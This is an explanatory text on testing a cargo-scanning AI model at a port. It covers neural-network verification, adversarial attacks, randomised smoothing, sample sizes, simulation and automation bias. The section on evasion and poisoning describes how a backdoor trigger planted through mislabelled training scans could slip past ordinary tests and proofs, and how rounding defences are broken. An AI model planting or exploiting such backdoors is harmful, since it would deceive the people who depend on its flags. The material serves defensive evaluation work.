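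Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are even harder to verify. The benchmark devoted to them uses networks cut down to about 70,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 123 of its 200 questions. Language models may have billions of parameters, so proofs about a whole one are still a long way off.

### When a proof is wrong

Solvers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which made one error. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or the designers knew the answer in advance. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions. This may be a real advance, but ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks, and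 false proofs on this one could have gone undetected because the designers had removed most of the questions with easy counterexamples.

The practical answer for an evaluator is to run two solvers that share as little code as possible and to include some questions with known answers. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, makes the first of these easier. Two researchers built it in about two months using an AI coding assistant, which wrote the program, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track.

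A correct proof about a model may not hold on the computer that runs it. Solvers generally treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences in the order or precision of calculations and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. An honest vendor is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so this matters most when the port does not trust its supplier. Testers who suspect tampering should attack the model on the port's own hardware as well as verify it.

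### What an attack adds

A typical attack on a network follows the slope of the error, as training does, but changes the input instead of the parameters. For each pixel, it calculates whether making the pixel brighter or darker would lower the score. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, brings any pixel that has passed the permitted limit back within it, and repeats. Many verifiers run such a search first because it takes little computation and, if it succeeds, there is no need to attempt a proof.

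The competition results show that a basic tool can be much better at finding counterexamples than at producing proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but produced only 27 per cent as many proofs. Its search also fails when faults are well hidden. On a benchmark whose designers hid faults from standard attacks, SuperSimple found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A port that hired someone to run only the basic attack could therefore receive a report of no faults for a model that has dozens.

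Attack and proof together give limits on robust accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right and would still get right after any permitted change. Suppose the port has 500 scans of containers with weapons and lets every pixel change by one grey level. The model flags 475 of the unaltered scans. An attack makes it miss 60 of those, so the robust detection rate is at most

(475 − 60)/500 = 83 per cent.

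A verifier proves for 340 of the scans that no permitted change can hide the weapon, so the rate is at least 340/500 = 68 per cent. The remaining 75 scans are unresolved. The model fails if the port requires 85 per cent and passes if it requires 65 per cent. If the requirement is 80 per cent, the evaluator cannot yet tell whether the model passes and should report both limits.

Research papers that report only the share of cases proved robust can mislead. Ladner and colleagues list two networks that classify small photographs, both trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel. The verifier proved the smaller network robust on 66.0 per cent of test cases and the wider one on 60.3 per cent, which makes the smaller look better. But it ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of cases for the smaller network and 14.3 per cent for the wider. If it settled all the others correctly, the true figure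 is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the smaller network and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wider, so either could be more robust.

The same table shows that training a model to resist larger changes lowers its ordinary accuracy. The smaller design had an ordinary accuracy of 84 per cent when trained to resist changes of up to 2/255, but only 57 per cent when trained to resist changes of up to 8/255. A port would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy on everyday cargo in return for protection against changes that smugglers might never make.

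### Randomised smoothing

Another kind of guarantee, randomised smoothing, works for large networks because it never looks inside them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the usual form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Software makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority answer. This vote is in effect a new model, the smoothed model. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the original model flags a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, the smoothed model flags every scan within a distance

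R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original scan. The distance between two scans is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their pixels. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the scan a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. This lowers the probability of a flag most when the copies that the model flags all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. The probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

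Suppose the port measures brightness from 0 to 1 and uses noise with σ = 0.25. The model flags 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of one scan. To allow for sampling error, the tester takes p to be at least 0.975. Since Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96, the certified distance is 0.25 × 1.96 = 0.49.

This covers only small changes when they are spread over many pixels. If all million pixels in the scan change equally, each can change by 0.49/√1,000,000 = 0.00049, which is an eighth of one grey level. If only 2,500 pixels change, perhaps the area of a pistol, each can change by 0.49/√2,500 = 0.0098, or two and a half grey levels. A smuggler who lays a steel plate over the pistol changes those pixels by far more, so that case is not covered.

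The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the smoothed model passes a container with a weapon in it, a certificate for that scan means it would pass all the similar scans too. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so the port would have to run the vote on live traffic and accept any loss of accuracy from the noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a distance of 0.5. That was a notable result for networks of that size, but it is far below the port's 95 per cent.

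### Evasion, poisoning and informed attackers

Real attackers can change an input by more than the distance a proof covers. In 2025 the US standards institute, NIST, published a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which they occur. It also covers attacks on generative systems, including the hijacking of agents through text they read. Evasion and poisoning are the two classes of attack that can corrupt the flags raised by a model like the port's.

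In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a deployed model. NIST distinguishes attackers who know everything about the model, those who have partial knowledge, and those who can only send it inputs and observe the outputs. A smuggler can choose how to pack a container but cannot edit pixels inside the port's computer. The port's testers should therefore have people pack test containers to hide weapons from the model. They should also run digital attacks, which are faster and may suggest what to try with real cargo.

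In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, cause an error on particular cases, or plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a chosen pattern appears. Suppose a corrupt employee adds training scans that show weapons beside a certain arrangement of metal rods, and labels the scans harmless. The trained model might still flag 95 per cent of the contraband in an ordinary test, because no test container holds the rods. A proof of robustness around ordinary scans would also miss the backdoor, because adding the rods changes the scan by more than the proof covers.

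So testing for poisoning has to begin with the data. The port can trace each label to an inspection record and restrict who can change the labels. It can also test its safeguards by planting 50 mislabelled scans in a copy of the training set. If the safeguards catch 40, they would probably miss about one in five similar scans planted by a real attacker, and more if the attacker hides them better than the testers did.

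Developers often add a defence and show that known attacks no longer work, which is weak evidence that the model is secure. Suppose the port's vendor rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the model sees it. A tiny change to a pixel now usually makes no difference to the score, so an attack that follows the slope of the error finds no slope and stops. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it while working out which way to move each pixel, then test the altered image on the full system. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from a leading conference. They found that seven relied on this kind of effect, and broke six completely and the other in part.

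The evaluator should therefore give the testers full details of the defence and time to design an attack against it. A port cannot rely on a vendor's former employees to keep a secret, or assume that smugglers cannot buy the same product. Real attackers may well have less access, as the National Academies committee argued, so the evaluator should report separately what an attacker with realistic access can do.

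### Whether anyone can prove the properties that matter

A sceptic of formal verification could accept every proof in this section and still think that the port has learned little from them. Most of the image benchmarks test whether the model's answer stays the same when pixels change slightly. A proof for 500 scans covers only slight variations of those scans, and the next container's scan will not be among them. The port needs to know whether the model finds pistols among engine parts, but that requirement has no exact specification for a solver to check.

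ACAS Xu is a favourable case in this respect because its networks replaced a table that already gave the right advice for many situations, so engineers had something to compare them with. Even so, one of the properties was a poor requirement. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but this was false for 35 of the networks. The engineers later decided the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The attempted proof was useful because it prompted a review of the requirement, but a successful proof would have been no more useful than the property it established.

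The sceptic is largely right about models that process images, but much less so about small controllers. Each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network is a physical quantity, so an engineer can state a meaningful rule, such as advising a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A solver can then check that rule for every combination of inputs in the stated range. Another 2026 benchmark covers control systems with two to six inputs and tests whether a safety condition holds across the whole range of states. Three tools settled all 12 questions, half of them by proof. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, along with properties to check, such as the direction in which the prediction must move as the readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about these networks.

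The weak point of proofs about controllers is their description of the world outside the network. In the drone benchmark, a second small network approximates the physics of flight. The proof therefore shows that the controller is stable under that approximation, and flight tests have to show whether the approximation is good enough. Similarly, in a benchmark based on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, a network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, so a solver can check every position in a range. The guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway.

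Proof also suits runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a system while it operates and switch to a safe action when something is wrong. At the port, a monitor could keep the gate shut unless four conditions hold: a result has arrived, a technician calibrated the scanner that day, the dark area of the scan is below a set limit, and the model's score is below the threshold. Four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations, so a tester can run them all and confirm that the gate opens for exactly one. This result doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has or how it behaves.

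Some monitors are themselves learned models. The 2026 competition includes two networks with about 4,000 parameters each, and their designers suggest that such small models could filter the inputs to a larger language system. One of the two detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The best solvers settled all 1,080 questions about these networks and found counterexamples for 662, even though the designers had trained the networks to resist changes to their inputs. Each network's input is 30 numbers that a much larger, unverified model computes from a sentence. Some counterexamples may therefore match no real sentence, and some rewordings may fall outside the range that a proof covers.

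Monitors also add to inspectors' work. If the port's monitor holds 1 per cent of 2,000 containers a day because of dense cargo or a late result, inspectors have 20 more containers to check each day, on top of the roughly 40 false alarms the requirements allow the model. When the model gives a low score to a pistol packed in ordinary cargo, all four conditions hold and the gate opens. To find out how often that happens, the port has to test the model on containers whose contents it knows.

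## Testing on data, how many cases and which ones

The port requires its model to detect at least 95 per cent of containers with contraband. To check this, testers need containers whose contents they know. Genuine examples of contraband are rare, and staging them with real weapons and cargo is expensive, so the testers need to work out the smallest number that would support the 95 per cent claim.

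### The smallest test that can pass the model

Let p be the highest acceptable miss rate, here 0.05. A model with exactly this miss rate flags any one contraband container with probability 1 − p, and flags n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want such a model to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

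n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 this is −2.996/−0.0513 = 58.4, so the port needs 59 containers and the model must flag all of them.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many cases.

Statisticians call this a test with 95 per cent confidence, because a model at or above the limit would fail at least 95 per cent of the time. The chance that a model that passed is good enough also depends on how many of the models vendors submit are bad, so it may not be 95 per cent.

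A test with no allowance for misses is hard on good models too. A model that misses only 2 per cent of contraband would pass the 59-container test with probability 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30 per cent. If the port allows one miss, the probability that a model at the 5 per cent limit passes is the chance of no misses plus the chance of exactly one:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 93. A larger test that allows more misses gives the same protection against bad models and is less likely to reject good ones.

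| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a model with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 59 containers, see one miss, and then add 34 more to reach 93, a model at the limit has a second way to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. Repeated attempts have a larger effect. If a vendor submits ten versions, all at the 5 per cent limit, and the port tests each on 59 fresh containers, the chance that at least one passes is about 39 per cent.

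The limit on false alarms is much easier to check, since almost every container is harmless. If the model screens 2,000 containers in one day and raises at most 29 false alarms, the port can be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 2 per cent. Inspectors can count the false alarms by opening only the flagged containers.

### Independent and representative cases

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and representative of those the model will meet. Suppose the testers stage 12 containers and scan each one five times, for 60 scans in all. If the model always gives the same answer for all five scans of a container, they have tested only 12 cases. A model with a 5 per cent miss rate would then have a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of flagging all 12 containers, and a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above 22 per cent.

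Usually the scans of one container agree partly, and testers can estimate how much they are worth:

effective number of cases = n/(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of scans per container and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. With ρ = 0.5, the 60 scans give as much information as 60/3 = 20 independent scans. The same problem arises if one team packs all the containers in the same way, or if the test scans come from the same shipments as the training data.

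Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, criticise a similar mistake that is common in language-model evaluation, calculating margins of error from the normal curve when the test is small. If the port's model flags 60 of 60 independent containers, the usual formula gives a detection rate of 100 per cent with a margin of zero, while the exact calculation gives a lower limit of 95.1 per cent.

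*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the port's model flags 475 of 500 test scans, its detection rate on those scans is exactly 95 per cent. As an estimate for future scans of the same kind, that figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points either way, and more if the scans come in clusters. A vendor can truthfully quote the 95 per cent without the margin, but the port needs the margin because it will use the model on future scans.

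### The driverless-car calculation

When failures are very rare, testing can require more cases than anyone could practically collect. The classic example is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, which calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. The report treats each mile as a trial and uses the formula above, with p = 0.0000000109. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

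That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths to estimate a death rate at the human level to within 20 per cent. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars are harder to assess this way because they have fewer failures to count. Google's cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, so road testing before release could not have settled the question.

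Waiting for proof could also lead to more deaths. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), cars might reach human standards sooner if allowed on the road early, though a crash by an immature system could turn the public against the whole industry.

Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so measuring their rate takes less driving. At the reported human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the formula requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has since reported 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, it reports a reduction of 95 per cent, or 55 crashes, which implies that about 3 occurred where the benchmark predicts 58. These are the company's own comparisons and depend on how well the benchmark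 matches the roads its cars use. The numbers are still large enough to be informative about injuries, but they come from cars already in public service, so they could not have informed the first decision to release those cars.

The port's 95 per cent requirement is far from this limit. But if the authority wanted to show that the model misses at most one nuclear device in 100,000, it would need almost 300,000 staged examples without a miss. It would do better to rely partly on a separate radiation detector and test that as well.

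### Sampling each kind of cargo

The port's operating conditions cover dry cargo, and the authority is considering whether to add refrigerated containers, whose insulation and machinery clutter the scans. Suppose the model detects 98 per cent of contraband in dry cargo and 68 per cent in refrigerated cargo. If 10 per cent of the containers with contraband are refrigerated, the overall detection rate is

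0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.68 = 0.95,

and the model meets the requirement. At another port, where half of them are refrigerated, the same model detects

0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.83.

Neither port can use the other's overall figure, but each can combine the two separate rates with its own proportions of container types. The first port also has reason to look at the separate rates, because smugglers who learn about the difference can switch to refrigerated containers.

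In stratified sampling, testers divide cases into groups and decide how many to take from each. If the first port has 200 contraband containers to stage, it might match the mix of its normal traffic and make 20 of them refrigerated. If the model then flags 14 of the 20, the detection rate for refrigerated cargo could plausibly be from 46 to 88 per cent. If the port instead stages 100 refrigerated containers and the model flags 68, the range narrows to 58 to 77 per cent.

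This greater precision need not make the overall estimate worse. For a weighted average, the standard error is

√(Σ W² × d × (1 − d)/n)

where W is a group's share of contraband in use, d its detection rate and n its number of test cases. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin.

| Test sample | Margin with 10% refrigerated | Margin with 50% refrigerated |
|---|---|---|
| 180 dry, 20 refrigerated | ±2.8 points | ±10.3 points |
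| 100 dry, 100 refrigerated | ±2.6 points | ±4.8 points |

The equal split is slightly better even at the port with little refrigerated traffic, because the model's results vary more on refrigerated cargo. At the other port it halves the margin. An evaluation body that tests for many ports therefore has good reason to sample every important group heavily and publish the results by group.

Stratification works only for groups the testers have thought of. The testers should also record other features of each scan, such as the packing company or the age of the scanner, so they can look for patterns among the misses. They should check any such pattern on new scans, because if they look at 40 features, a few will probably seem important by chance.

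### Combinations of conditions

Some failures occur only when several conditions coincide. Suppose the detection rate is 98 per cent for light cargo on the port's older scanner, 97 per cent for dense cargo on the same scanner, and 96 per cent for light cargo on the new one. A tester who had changed one condition at a time would add the one-point and two-point drops and expect 95 per cent for dense cargo on the new scanner. The actual rate might be 80 per cent, and the tester would find this only by testing that combination.

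A designed experiment varies several conditions together according to a plan, which uses test cases more efficiently than changing one condition at a time. For example, a tester with 300 scans may want to measure the effects of a new scanner and of dense cargo. Changing one condition at a time, the tester might use 100 scans as a baseline, 100 with the new scanner and 100 with dense cargo, so each comparison uses 200 scans. If the tester instead puts 75 scans in each of the four combinations of scanner and cargo density, all 300 contribute to estimating the average effect of each condition.

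Full designs grow quickly. Four conditions with three settings each have 81 combinations, and ten such conditions have 59,049. Testers can instead choose a small set in which every pair of settings appears at least once. For four conditions, nine staged containers are enough:

| Cargo | Position | Weapon | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | Front | Pistol | Flat |
| Textiles | Middle | Rifle | Upright |
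| Textiles | Rear | Rifle parts | Edge-on |
| Furniture | Front | Rifle | Edge-on |
| Furniture | Middle | Rifle parts | Flat |
| Furniture | Rear | Pistol | Upright |
| Machinery | Front | Rifle parts | Upright |
| Machinery | Middle | Pistol | Edge-on |
| Machinery | Rear | Rifle | Flat |

The four columns form six pairs, each with nine combinations of settings, and the nine containers cover all 54 combinations. The test will therefore detect a model that always misses edge-on pistols. It does not reveal a fault that appears only when three particular settings occur together, such as an upright pistol among machinery. Because each combination of two settings appears in only one container, the test could also easily miss a fault that occurs one time in five. The method is useful for finding faults with few containers, but it gives poor estimates of how often they occur.

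Testers can also calculate the combinatorial coverage of an existing data set, which is the share of possible combinations it contains. If the training scans include 45 of the 54 pairs, their coverage is 83 per cent, and the nine missing pairs are obvious places to test. The Department of Defense lists combinatorial coverage among the measures that researchers are developing to compare training and test data. Testers learn nothing about unfamiliar conditions if the two sets are too similar, and may learn little from the model's failures if they are too different.

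A learned model can behave unexpectedly between tested points, so the Department of Defense expects that testers may need denser and more widely spread test points than the usual formulas for an efficient experiment suggest. It also mentions giving priority to unusual cases and to regions where the training data are sparse.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Searching for failures is the quickest way to learn how the model can fail, but the results do not show how often it will fail in use. If testers try 200 increasingly awkward arrangements and the model misses 30, the 15 per cent reflects their skill at finding awkward arrangements.

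Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on hard cases and still calculate a rate for ordinary use. They deliberately include too many hard cases and then give each one less weight:

estimated miss rate = (1/n) × Σ (weight × result)

The result is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The weight is how likely the case is in use divided by how likely it is in the test.

Suppose 1 per cent of smuggled weapons lie edge-on behind dense machinery. The port makes 1,000 simulated scans, half of them of this hard kind. Each hard scan has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each easy one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the model misses 200 of the hard scans and none of the easy ones, the estimate is

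(200 × 0.02)/1,000 = 0.004,

or 0.4 per cent. An ordinary random sample would contain only about 10 hard cases, and the port would need about 62,000 scans to estimate the rate as precisely.

That comparison assumes that the model never misses an easy case, which 500 detections do not prove. By the formula for tests without a miss, the miss rate on easy cases could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. Since easy cases are 99 per cent of the total, they could add about 0.6 percentage points to the estimate and more than double it. A single miss among them would add 0.2 points, as much as 99 misses among the hard ones. Importance sampling measures known weaknesses efficiently, but the port still needs a large ordinary sample to limit the effect of unknown ones.

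### When simulated scans count as evidence

Simulation lets the port insert the image of a rifle into thousands of real cargo scans at almost no cost. It also allows tests that would be dangerous to perform for real, and most tools for automated searches need a simulator. But if the model scores 97 per cent on 10,000 simulated scans, that score and its margin of 0.3 points apply only to simulated scans. The model could score much lower on real rifles if the inserted ones have sharper edges.

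Testers validate the simulator for a particular purpose by comparing it with reality. At the port, a simulator that is good enough for training inspectors might be useless for estimating detection rates. US defence testers must validate simulations formally, following the procedures in the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024) for checking and approving those that support operational and live-fire tests. DOT&E requires the approval to rest on checks designed for the intended use. It also tells testers to validate the full simulated system as well as its components, because accurate components can still interact inaccurately.

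The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, recommends designed experiments to choose the live and simulated runs and formal statistical tests to compare them. The port could stage 100 real containers and simulate the same 100 arrangements. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Flagged in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in reality | 89 | 1 |
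| Missed in reality | 8 | 2 |

The model detects 90 of the real weapons and 97 of the simulated ones. The results differ for nine containers, and in eight of these the model detects only the simulated weapon. If differences were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time, so the simulated weapons are probably too easy to detect.

The port could correct for this by subtracting the seven-point gap from the simulated result, which gives 90 per cent. But the gap was estimated from only 100 pairs, so the corrected estimate has a margin of about 5.7 points, compared with 5.9 from the 100 real containers alone. The 10,000 simulated scans add almost nothing because the simulator is poor at predicting which real weapons the model will miss. If only three of the 100 pairs had disagreed, the margin would fall to about 3.4 points and the simulation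 would be worth having.

Matching averages are also not enough to validate a simulator. If the model misses ten real and ten simulated weapons, but in different containers, the simulator reproduces the overall miss rate while misrepresenting the conditions that cause misses. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that real and simulated results agree. With ten pairs of real and simulated cases, even five disagreements in the same direction would not reach the usual 5 per cent significance level in a two-sided test. The port should decide in advance how large a gap between real and simulated results it can accept, and run enough real tests to show that the gap is smaller.

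The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) covers statistical methods for such comparisons, including how to handle unbalanced data and measure uncertainty. For learned models, the Department of Defense warns that these methods cannot validate a simulator under conditions where there is no live data and the system may behave very differently. It also expects that a simulator already approved for conventional systems will probably need new approval for AI, because a learned model may react to details that would not affect a human or an older program. For example, an error in the texture of simulated steel might change the model's score even if it made no difference to inspectors.

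Simulation is most realistic when it runs the system's actual software on the intended processors. That is slow and expensive, so the department suggests a series of simulators, using the more accurate ones to check the assumptions of the faster ones. The port could search for failures with inserted images, try to reproduce the worst ones in a detailed model of X-ray physics, and stage real containers to test those that still occur. A miss that recurs with a real weapon is good evidence of a fault, even if the simulator's overall detection rate is wrong. Showing that the model is safe requires a much better simulator, because the simulator must include whatever would make the model fail.

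### What the 2025 guidebook requires of a test plan

In 1994, two professional societies held a three-day symposium on how much testing is enough. Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019), in *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later*, concluded that no single approach could answer the question. They found substantial progress in using statistics and simulation, but minimal progress on AI and on making the costs of testing visible. Without good cost figures, a programme can't easily tell whether another 100 test cases are worth buying.

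The developmental testing guidebook of February 2025 does not give a required number of test cases either. Its checklist calls for a "sufficient density of test points" to detect anomalous behaviour and leaves testers to justify what is sufficient. The guidebook is more specific about the test plan, which the Department of Defense expects to include a schedule, test events for performance, reliability, cybersecurity and interoperability, and a list of tools with a strategy for validating them. The plan should also include complete resource estimates and a table that links each coming decision to the information needed to make it. The table is useful to the port because it shows which tests would not affect any decision.

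The checklist has four steps. Testers first evaluate the data, then the model alone, then the whole system with the model inside it, and finally performance after release. Not every question applies to every programme. Several of them would change the port's plan:

- **Do the data cover the intended use, and can the port defend how it divided them?** Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing. The department suggests dividing this further, with one part for the developers and another for outside testers, and recommends that testers take part in the division. The port's testers would keep all scans of one shipment in the same part.
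- **Does the plan distinguish average from worst-case performance?** The port would need one budget for the random sample and another for the search.
- **Does the measure match the mission?** A model that never flags anything is 99.99 per cent accurate if one container in 10,000 holds contraband. The port should therefore report detection and false alarms separately, and check which of them the vendor's training or payment rewards.
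- **Does the contract give testers access?** Standard clauses on data and software may not include training data or the model itself, and without the training data the port cannot check whether its test scans are really new.

The department also wants plans to identify which tests will happen once and which will recur, since developers usually train several models before they find a satisfactory one. This affects how many containers the port has to stage. If developers see the results for individual scans and adjust the model to them, those scans are no longer a fair test of the next version. The port should therefore keep some scans as sequestered test data, which the evaluator never shows to developers, and budget for replacements. If the vendor gets three official attempts, each on 181 fresh contraband scans, the port needs 543. The port should also set a stricter standard for each attempt,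 because a model at the limit with up to a 5 per cent chance of passing one attempt has up to a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three.

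## Validating the system with its users in real conditions

Suppose the port's model passes every test on data, flagging 95 per cent of the containers with contraband and 2 per cent of the harmless ones on fresh scans. The port could still stop less contraband with the model than without it, because inspectors decide which containers to open, and tests on data don't include the inspectors.

### One real alarm in 211

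Traffic at the port has grown to 5,000 containers a day, and one in 10,000 carries contraband. That last figure is the base rate, the share of all cases in use that are real targets. On an average day the model produces

correct flags: 5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.475

false alarms: 5,000 × 0.9999 × 0.02 = 99.99.

Suppose a model screens 5,000 containers a day, where one container in 10,000 holds contraband, and it flags 95 per cent of containers with contraband and 2 per cent of those without. Inspectors then get about 100 alarms a day, of which about one in 211 is real (0.475/(0.475 + 99.99) = 0.0047). A test on 500 containers with contraband and 500 without would not have shown this, because the model would have raised 475 correct flags and 10 false ones, making 98 per cent of its alarms real. The detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both settings, but contraband is much rarer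 in use than in the test.

If five inspectors share the alarms, each handles 20 per shift and gets a real one about once in 11 shifts. An inspector will soon learn that flags are almost always wrong and may start to release flagged containers after a glance at the scan. This is a mistake under the prices in the port's requirements, because a flagged container's chance of holding contraband is more than nine times the threshold of 0.0005. But an inspector who releases every flagged container is right 210 times out of 211 and rarely hears about the exception.

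Suppose that before the port had the model, inspectors read every scan and stopped 75 per cent of the contraband. The model flags 95 per cent of the containers with contraband. Inspectors now look only at flagged containers, and they wrongly release a quarter of those with contraband. The port therefore stops 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71 per cent, of the contraband, which is less than before, even though the model detects more than the inspectors used to.

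More accurate flags would help, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.09 per cent for even one alarm in ten to be real at the same detection rate.

### Trusting the model too much

People can also rely on a model too heavily, accepting its recommendation despite evidence against it. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An inspector who ignores flags can still make errors of omission by assuming that a container without a flag is safe.

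*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how AI suggestions affect radiologists' accuracy. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. These figures are probably better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a clinic, since the researchers invented the system and its errors were frequent.

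The evaluation also has to weigh the harm from incorrect AI feedback against the benefit from correct feedback. In the radiography experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. On those figures, feedback improves average accuracy if it is right more than about 26 per cent of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the break-even point is about 42 per cent. These averages count all errors equally, but a missed weapon matters far more to the port than an unnecessary inspection.

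A good model doesn't always improve its users' performance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Automation bias also doesn't appear in every setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers found no sign in physicians' notes that the chatbot's assessments had shifted their decisions.

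Testers therefore have to measure the effect for their own users. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the user's first decision, the model's result and the user's final decision. If the port did this for 200 scans, it might find that the model led inspectors to correct 12 errors and abandon 9 correct decisions. Reporting only the net gain of 3 would hide the 9 correct decisions that inspectors abandoned. The same review also gives a reason to test with the people who operate the equipment. When 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, the model's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on the operator.

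### Three designs, from weakest to strongest

In silent running, the model processes live traffic but nobody sees its flags, so inspectors work as before. The port learns how many alarms to expect, whether results arrive before the gate opens and how the model handles real cargo. It learns less about detection, because only about 45 of the 450,000 containers the port handles in 90 days hold contraband. That is fewer than the 59 cases needed for the smallest test the model could pass, and the port knows the contents only of containers that somebody opened. It should therefore open a random sample of the containers that only the model flagged. Silent running cannot show how inspectors respond to flags.

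A before-and-after comparison does include the inspectors. The port switches the flags on and compares its results with those of an earlier period. Suppose it finds 11 smuggled shipments in the month before and 14 in the month after. The standard deviation of the difference is about √(11 + 14) = 5, so a rise of 3 could easily be chance. Even a large rise could come from more smuggling or a new tip-off scheme. Comparing the change with that at a similar port without the model rules out some of these explanations, but the ports may differ in other ways.

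The port could run a randomised trial by tossing a coin before each shift to decide whether inspectors see the model's flags. Smuggling and staffing would then affect both groups equally on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the flags. The low base rate again makes this difficult. Suppose inspectors stop 75 per cent of contraband without the flags and 90 per cent with them. In a year, each group of shifts would meet about 91 contraband shipments, and inspectors would stop about 68 without the flags and 82 with them. The trial would need about six years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

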